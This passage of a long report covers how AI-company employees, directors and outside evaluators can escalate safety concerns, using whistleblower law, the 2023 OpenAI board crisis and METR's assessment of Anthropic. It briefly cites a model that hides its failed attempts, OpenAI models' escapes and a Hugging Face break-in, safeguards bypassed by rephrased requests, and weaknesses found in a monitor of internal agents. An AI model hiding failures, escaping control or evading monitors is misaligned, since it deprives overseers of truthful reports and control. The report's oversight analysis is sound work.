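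California's general whistleblower law would probably remain in force, because the FRONTIER Act preserves laws that apply to everyone. The act would also require large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so an employee who reported a skipped test would still be reporting a violation of law, but a federal one. Section 1107.1's protection for reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law is more at risk because it comes only from SB 53, and a court might have to decide whether it still applied. If Congress also passed Grassley's bill, which protects reports of federal violations, employees across the country would be protected when they reported breaches of these frameworks.

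The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. No vote by the full House was known by early December.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive sets minimum rights, which each member state implements through its own law. The protection for AI Act reports began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, without changing Article 87. But employees can't report a breach of a duty that has not yet taken effect, so any delay also limits what they can report.

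The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, directors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, if they learned of the breach through work. It also protects people who help them, and colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish in their place. LawAI thinks SB 53's omission of relatives deters people from reporting in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

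A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach of the EU rules. The breach can be one that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to, or an act that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. Running a required test in a way designed to find nothing might be such an act. The directive has no general protection for reports of dangers, so the employee has to connect the concern to a duty in the AI Act or another EU law.

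The employee may go straight to an authority without first reporting to the company. If the employer then punishes them, the court must presume the punishment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had good reasons. This presumption has no 90-day limit. The employee is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection does not excuse a crime committed to obtain the information, such as breaking into a computer.

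An employee may go public and keep the directive's protection if the national authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. For example, an engineer in Paris who tells the French authority about a missing test on 3 March and has heard nothing of substance by late June could then go to a newspaper.

An employee may also go public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may do the same if reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or has little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company. The right covers only information needed to reveal the breach, so it would cover an article reporting that a company skipped testing its model for biological weapons risks, but probably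 not the model's instructions for making a pathogen.

Ganz and Koch call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in American law, but recommend it at least for imminent and material dangers. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public warnings, even in an emergency.

The European AI Office, which opened a reporting tool in November 2025, is the natural recipient for concerns about general-purpose models. Insiders can send documents through an encrypted website in any official EU language, without giving a name. They can also receive and answer questions anonymously, which avoids the common difficulty of following up on anonymous tips. Ganz and Koch advised the office on the channel. People who used it before August 2026 could not yet rely on Article 87, though other EU laws might have protected them.

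The directive protects people who report to EU bodies, but its deadlines bind only member states' authorities, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. It is therefore less clear when an employee who has heard nothing from the office may go public. Also reporting to a national authority would give the employee a clearer deadline. Someone employed in California can use the tool too, but they would probably struggle to hold an American employer to a European ban on retaliation in an American court. They may have a better claim under American statutes, though these mostly cover reports to American authorities.

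### Britain

Britain has a general whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, but none specific to AI. The Act matters to the AI industry because Google DeepMind is based in London and several American developers have offices there. It protects workers, including employees, agency staff and some contractors. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these.

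The danger standard is met if someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if the employer has broken no rule and the harm would fall far short of a catastrophe. But the worker must disclose information, not just an opinion. A researcher who writes that "this model is reckless" has a weak claim. A stronger message would say how many times the model hid a failed attempt and explain how that could lead to someone's death.

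Workers can get protection most easily for a report to their employer. To be protected when reporting to a regulator, a worker must choose one that the government has "prescribed" for the subject, and must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. In 2025 the prescribed list included the Information Commissioner for data protection, the Health and Safety Executive for risks that arise from work, and Members of Parliament for matters that others on the list deal with. It did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

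An insider can still report to the institute under the Act's rules for wider disclosures. If they have already told their employer substantially the same thing, they may tell almost anyone, provided they believe the allegation is substantially true, are not acting for personal gain, and act reasonably. To judge reasonableness, a tribunal would consider who received the information and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality. A confidential letter to a government institute that knows how to test models should seem much more reasonable than publishing the same letter in a newspaper. But the worker finds out whether the tribunal agrees only after taking the risk of disclosing. Adding the institute to the list would remove much of that uncertainty.

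A contract cannot take these rights away. Dismissing someone mainly for a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, even on their first day in the job, and the law sets no limit on compensation. An employee who applies within seven days of the dismissal can ask the tribunal to continue their pay until the full hearing. Because that deadline is so short, anyone who expects to be dismissed should find a lawyer beforehand.

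### The four sample concerns under each law

The table applies these laws to the four concerns described earlier. It assumes that the employee works for a large developer in the place named, has reasonable grounds for the concern, and reports it to a suitable authority.

| Concern | California | New York | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company made a false public statement about catastrophic risk | Yes, for any employee, if the statement was materially misleading | Yes, if it broke a law or concealed a substantial and specific danger | Probably, if the company also misled the AI Office or consumers | Possibly, if it broke a legal duty or concealed a danger to people |
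| The company skipped a test that its framework requires | Yes, for any employee | Yes once the RAISE Act applies in January 2027; until then, mainly if the gap creates a substantial danger | Probably, if the AI Act required the evaluation | Only if the missing test is likely to endanger someone |
| A model hides its failures, and no rule forbids its use | Covered employees only, if a catastrophe could follow; any employee, if the company failed to report a critical safety incident | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Possibly, if the company neglected its duty to assess and reduce the risk; less clear for a model used only internally | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone |
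| Executives speed up a release to beat a rival | No, unless the hurry leads to a breach or a specific catastrophic danger | Unlikely | No, unless the hurry leads to a breach | Unlikely, without facts that point to a danger |

California's rules work best when the company has broken a written promise, while New York's and Britain's work best when the danger is clear but no rule yet covers it. Which law applies normally depends on where the insider works, but they can sometimes choose how to describe the concern. An ordinary engineer in California who has found the deceptive model should look for a missing incident report or a broken framework commitment and begin with that. A researcher in London with the same evidence should begin with the danger to people.

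None of these laws gives much help to an employee who thinks that racing a rival is itself dangerous. It would be hard for a court to decide when a business strategy becomes a specific danger, or for officials to say what the company should have done instead.

### Whether the recipients can act

A protected report achieves little if the official who receives it cannot understand it or has no power to respond. When a catastrophic danger breaks no law, Section 1107.1 most clearly protects an employee who reports it to California's Attorney General. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks SB 53, but LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene when no law is broken. The Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' own incident reports, but it lacks clear powers to make them change what they are doing, and it is not an authorised recipient for a covered employee who reports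 a danger without a violation.

The same section allows reports to a "federal authority", a term that SB 53 doesn't define and that may not include members of Congress. LawAI found no federal body with established jurisdiction over these risks. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Some federal staff may therefore know how to read a safety evaluation, but because the reviews are voluntary, they can't force a company to act on it.

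The European AI Office has the clearest powers of any current recipient, but its evaluation unit was small when it began using them. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical skill to test a worrying claim, but it has no legal power to stop a release and was not a prescribed recipient for whistleblowing disclosures.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary in the Commerce Department to run a confidential channel through which companies and members of the public could report critical safety incidents. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. The under secretary would have to review reports from developers ("shall") but not those from the public ("may"). An insider could report to a department with the power to intervene,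 but would have no guarantee that anyone would read the report and no new protection from retaliation.

Ganz and Koch argue that every agency that receives reports about AI needs its own technical experts or quick access to outside ones. They also want agencies to publish how many reports they receive, how long each takes and what results. Without these figures, insiders can hardly tell whether an agency that hasn't replied is investigating their report or has set it aside.

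Until agencies have that expertise, an insider can make a report easier to act on. The first page should state the rule or danger, the model, the date and the harm that could follow, in words a lawyer with no technical training would understand. It should also list the documents that would show whether the claim is true and who holds them, so officials can demand them from the company. The engineer with the empty record might write that the company promised in its framework to run a biological weapons test before every release, that the record had no result on 3 March, and that the head of evaluations would know whether anyone ran the test.

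An urgent report should give the release date at the top and ask for a reply before then. But SB 53 works mainly through fines after a violation, so an employee who needs to stop a launch this week should also keep pressing the people at the company who can still delay it.

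## What directors can do

A board of directors can order a delay, which an employee can only request. A single director has much less power, because the board needs a majority vote to use most of its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets most of their directors' duties, including what they must do when they hear of a danger.

### When ignoring a warning becomes a breach

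The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the organisation ahead of their own interests and their friendships with managers. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but it does not let them excuse disloyalty.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which Delaware courts have developed since the 1996 Caremark case. They must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must respond to its warnings. Atkins and Lockwood, in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, describe a failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty, so directors may have to pay damages personally. But liability is hard to prove. The law firm Goodwin (2019) explains that shareholders must show bad faith,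 meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that the company's food safety problems had grown steadily worse before the outbreak, yet there was no record that the board had ever discussed them. The directors replied that government inspectors visited the plants regularly. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court answered that complying with regulators did not show the board had its own system for monitoring food safety.

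*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 Max that killed 346 people. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and that it ignored red flags between that crash and the second, in March 2019. Boeing's own employees had also given warnings.

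In both cases, the courts decided only that the lawsuit could continue. The Boeing case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no court ruled on whether the directors were liable. Mondaq (2021) reports that the Boeing judge called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a judgment.

These cases suggest how a court might treat the engineer's missing biological weapons test. A board that never receives safety results resembles Blue Bell's, while one that learns of the missing result ten days before release and asks nothing resembles Boeing's after the first crash. Directors who ask, read the answer and approve a release that later goes wrong have probably met their duty, because they are liable for bad faith, not honest mistakes. SB 53 requires large developers to give their directors quarterly reports, which makes it harder for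 directors to claim they didn't know.

The oversight duty protects shareholders better than it protects the public. Shareholders enforce it by suing on the company's behalf, usually after a disaster has cost the company money. If a reckless release is profitable and harms only the public, the company may have no loss to sue over.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures change the board's powers

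Directors of an ordinary company can spend money on safety if they think it serves the shareholders in the long run. OpenAI and Anthropic run their businesses through public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a social purpose in their charters. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore delay a profitable release without showing that the delay will eventually benefit shareholders. But the people affected have no right to sue if the directors balance these interests badly.

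OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule. When the company restructured in October 2025, it accepted binding terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no seat on the corporation's board but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

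These powers depend on the nonprofit being independent of the company it controls. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the restructuring, reported in September that Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. If the nonprofit tried to remove the corporation's directors, most of the nonprofit's directors would therefore be voting on their own seats. OpenAI had agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026 but had not yet named one. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had told the committee about its models' earlier escapes before the models broke into Hugging Face.

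A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence in court in 2026, testifying that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the delays, so outsiders can't judge how serious the concerns were or how much the delays affected its business.

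Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, can appoint and remove a share of the company's board that grows over time to a majority. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. A director appointed by the trust must still balance safety against shareholders' interests, but investors can't simply vote that director out for blocking a profitable release. Under the 2023 terms, the trust itself can't halt a release, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

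### A director's steps, in order

Suppose a director of a large developer learns that the biological weapons test still has no result. The director can take seven steps, from mildest to most drastic. The duty of confidentiality that directors owe the company applies to every step but restricts each one differently.

1. **Demand information.** Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, and a court can enforce this. The director should ask for the test record itself and the name of whoever approved the release, because a management summary may leave out the problem. Confidentiality is no reason for the company to refuse, but it usually forbids the director to show the record to an outside expert without permission.
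2. **Record dissent.** A director who loses a vote should ask for the minutes to include the objection and the reasons for it. In the Boeing case, the court thought it reasonable to infer that helpful evidence missing from the company's documents did not exist, as the law firm Weil (2021) notes. If the minutes leave the objection out, the director can email it to the whole board. Publishing it would normally breach confidentiality.
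3. **Commission an independent inquiry.** This usually needs a vote of the board or of a committee with its own budget. The investigators should not depend on management for work, and they should interview the people who ran the tests. They can see confidential material once they have signed an agreement to protect it. If a law firm leads the inquiry, passing its advice to outsiders may cost the company the right to keep that advice out of court.
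4. **Delay the release.** A majority may agree more readily to a narrow condition, such as no release until the board has seen the test result, than to an open-ended halt. The board can announce a delay without revealing hazardous details, but a director who lost the vote can't announce the dispute.
5. **Replace the chief executive.** The board needs a majority, a successor who has agreed to serve and to defend the decision, and an explanation that staff and investors will find credible. It can authorise the company to publish its reasons. Before the vote, directors can consult only people whom they may lawfully tell, and should have a lawyer check the statement for defamation and privileged advice.
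6. **Go to the attorney general.** This is most useful at a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to sue on its behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general can also meet members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year and senior managers every quarter. A director who suspects a violation of law can disclose trade secrets to an official in confidence under the federal immunity, but should leave out the company's legal advice unless a lawyer approves. California's whistleblower laws protect employees, so an outside director may have no protection from retaliation.
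7. **Resign with reasons.** The director gives up a vote and all further access, so this makes sense only when neither is likely to help. The duty of confidentiality continues. At a listed company, a director who resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies can put the reasons in a letter, which the company must then file publicly.

An urgent danger may justify skipping some of these steps. If the release is tomorrow, a director should ask for the record and call a vote on a delay today, and leave the inquiry until afterwards.

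### The removal of Sam Altman

The most famous use of a board's powers at an AI company failed within five days. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation. Its six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Much of the evidence against Altman came from other executives. Sutskever told the independent directors about Altman's conduct, and they asked for supporting screenshots. He then prepared a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of sworn testimony from October 2025, most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever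 sent the memo by disappearing email to prevent leaks. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

The directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) reports that the alleged pattern also included misleading the board about safety processes and Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund.

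On 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. OpenAI gave no example. Brockman lost the chairmanship and soon quit the company.

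The board's position collapsed over the following weekend. Sutskever recalled that the directors held a brief call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies. Most of the directors were open to the idea, but Sutskever opposed it, and it went no further. The directors then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Within days, more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed.

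According to Fortune (2023), Toner later said that an OpenAI lawyer had pressured directors by warning that the firing could bring the company down and that they would breach their duties if they did not resign at once. The claim about their duties is legally doubtful, because the directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its mission, which doesn't always require the company to survive. Toner told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that this might be true in extreme circumstances but that it was "definitely" wrong at the time.

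Altman returned as chief executive four days after the board removed him. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

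### What Musk v. OpenAI added

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. At the trial in spring 2026, witnesses described much of the story under oath.

Some of the testimony supported the old board. Murati said Altman had claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*). McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman, however, told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

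Other testimony showed how little the directors had checked. In the 2025 deposition, Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several witnesses named in the memo because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in Murati's account, had gone through the safety review. The memo's claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs also came only from Murati, who in at least one case was repeating someone else's account.

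Murati's position was more complicated than the memo suggested. She stood by the criticisms but called them "completely management related", and she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She also testified that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

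David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove these facts, and Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

On 18 May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found, after two hours, that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors had been right to act. The witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati runs a competing company, and Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought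 the company was probably paying the legal bills for his deposition.

### Why the removal failed

The directors had good enough grounds to use their power, but their evidence was too thin to win over people who admired Altman. A board doesn't need proof of misconduct to replace a chief executive whose word it no longer trusts. WilmerHale accepted that this board had the right to do so, though it did not think that Altman had to go. Much of the memo was second-hand, although Murati's testimony has strengthened one of the most serious allegations. Toner and WilmerHale both said that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, so the case doesn't show what happens to a board that blocks a dangerous model.

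The evidence that the board prepared poorly is clearer. WilmerHale found that the board had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, notifying key stakeholders in advance or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", but had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The directors kept their plans secret because they feared that Altman would outmanoeuvre them. But before making Murati interim chief executive, they could still have found out in confidence whether she would publicly defend the decision. Toner later said that Murati had been waiting to see how events would turn out and had not realised that the outcome depended on her.

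The public explanation was also poor. Staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without examples, and a second statement on Sunday gave none either. Publishing examples might have exposed Murati as the source, which could explain why the board didn't, though no director is known to have given that reason. A better statement might not have saved the decision anyway. Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", yet she still worked for his return. If she was not persuaded after supplying much of the evidence, hundreds of employees who had seen none of it might not have been either.

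The remaining explanation is that the staff and Microsoft had enough leverage to overcome the board's formal power. No court or regulator overruled the directors, and they had the legal right to keep Altman out. But Microsoft's offer would have let nearly all the staff leave together and continue the same work under Altman, outside the nonprofit's control. Microsoft also influenced the terms of the settlement. Altman texted Murati that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo that a proposed arrangement for the board "doesn't work".

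Microsoft's offer explains why the board lost so quickly, but preparation still mattered. The offer was a threat only because the staff were willing to accept it, and the board might have kept enough of them if it had had Murati's support and a documented inquiry. Since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit can still replace the corporation's directors, but it still can't stop researchers from following a dismissed chief executive to another company. Delaying a model through the safety committee is easier than dismissing the chief executive, because it doesn't force employees to choose between the board and their leader.

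## What outside evaluators and auditors can do

Outside evaluators get access to a developer through a contract. The developer can usually refuse a request, end the work or choose someone else for the next model. But the developer also wants the evaluators' endorsement, which they can withhold without leaking anything or quitting a job.

### What the contract allows

Anthropic's agreements with METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, show how much the terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, though METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. For a larger assessment in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers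 that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

In October Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company says it cannot veto the team's findings. It can require redactions only within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls within those categories.

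Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that evaluators who work in a company's offices will come across secrets unrelated to their task. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. To prevent leaks, METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names (METR, 2026). This protects the developer, but it leaves a worried evaluator with few colleagues to consult.

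Before starting work, an evaluator should get written terms for raising concerns, because a developer has much less reason to agree to them once the evaluator has found something embarrassing. The contract should name the person who receives urgent findings and set a deadline for a reply. It should also state what the evaluator may publish, whether it may report to an authority, and what it may say if it withdraws.

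### From the safety lead to an authority

Suppose an outside team finds that a new model will help with a dangerous biological task if the user rephrases the request a few times, but the developer's draft safety report says independent testers found the safeguards effective.

The team should first send the developer's safety lead the evidence and the incorrect sentence. It should ask for both a correction and a better safeguard, because the developer could easily provide only the correction. The safety lead may also know something the team doesn't, such as that the team tested an old version of the model.

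If the safety lead does nothing, the team can write to the board or another body that oversees the executives. Such a body may have powers it hasn't used. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. A specific warning from an evaluator would give trustees or directors a reason to act.

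Meanwhile, the team can qualify its conclusion or withhold it. It could write that the safeguards stopped direct requests but not rephrased ones, or refuse to let the developer cite the team's work. This may be the most effective step before a release, and it discloses nothing confidential. But it has little effect on a developer that will release the model without an endorsement.

Evaluators can put more pressure on a developer by publishing their disagreement, if their contract allows it. METR (2026) wrote in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR accepted the conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so public criticism doesn't always end a relationship. But METR had criticised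 an argument, and a developer might react differently if an evaluator said a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

An evaluator can also withdraw publicly. Even a one-line announcement warns people that something may be wrong, but they will guess at the reason unless the contract lets the evaluator give it. Withdrawing ends the evaluator's access, and the developer may hire a more agreeable replacement.

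Finally, the team can notify an authority. The federal trade-secret immunity covers evaluators as well as employees, but the statute refers to individuals, so it less clearly protects the evaluation organisation itself. The immunity also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. For those, evaluators can sometimes lower the risk of a lawsuit by describing patterns across the industry instead of one client's secrets. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony of this kind that also covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

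These steps can overlap when time is short. The team can tell the safety lead and the board in one message that the developer is not allowed to cite the team's work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best-documented case of an evaluator using private evidence to contradict a developer. The dispute was over how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than anyone has planned for, and outsiders have less time to react.

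METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on training, staffing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

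Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

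METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a slow training run, and it may teach the researchers nothing.

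Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, by then the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the same redactions could also hide evidence that the company had been careless, and only METR and Anthropic know whether they did.

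METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic claimed publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It said that the report had understated the acceleration, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

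The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's criticism influenced that decision.

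The public statement in August was consistent with Anthropic's own central estimate but left out the company's doubts. An evaluator with access to both versions could have noticed the omission, but other outsiders could not. The correction came nearly three months later. If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic's models improved as much in that time as they once would have in almost six months.

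Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company employees. Gyges wrote this in September, and the fact that METR contradicted Anthropic in November is some evidence of independence, as are the commitments of about $71 million it had raised in six months. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR could tell the public that evidence was missing but could not publish that evidence or make Anthropic change its plans.

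### The scheme in "Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI"

Charnock and colleagues want to make arrangements like this one a regular practice. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. METR piloted the idea in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly.

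The paper describes four options for escalation: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, and a government body. It recommends using the last three in that order. The senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board, or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust. Particularly serious concerns that these failed to deal with would go to an appropriate government body, a step the paper suggests adding as the practice matures.

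Other parts of the proposal would make it harder for a developer to hide findings. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, list recommendations that the developer had not yet addressed, and state whether redactions affected their conclusions. The developer could redact sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. It would also have to explain why it refused any access and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted.

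In the biological task example, the team would know whom to tell, and the board would hear of the problem if the safety lead ignored it. The last step is harder to apply in the United States, where no federal agency has clear power to stop the release. The scheme is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the results could decline to renew it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised employee-like access, but that doesn't commit either company to every step of this procedure.

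### What auditors and company lawyers must do

Financial auditors have a legal duty to escalate. Under Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act at a company with publicly traded securities must follow a fixed procedure:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts.
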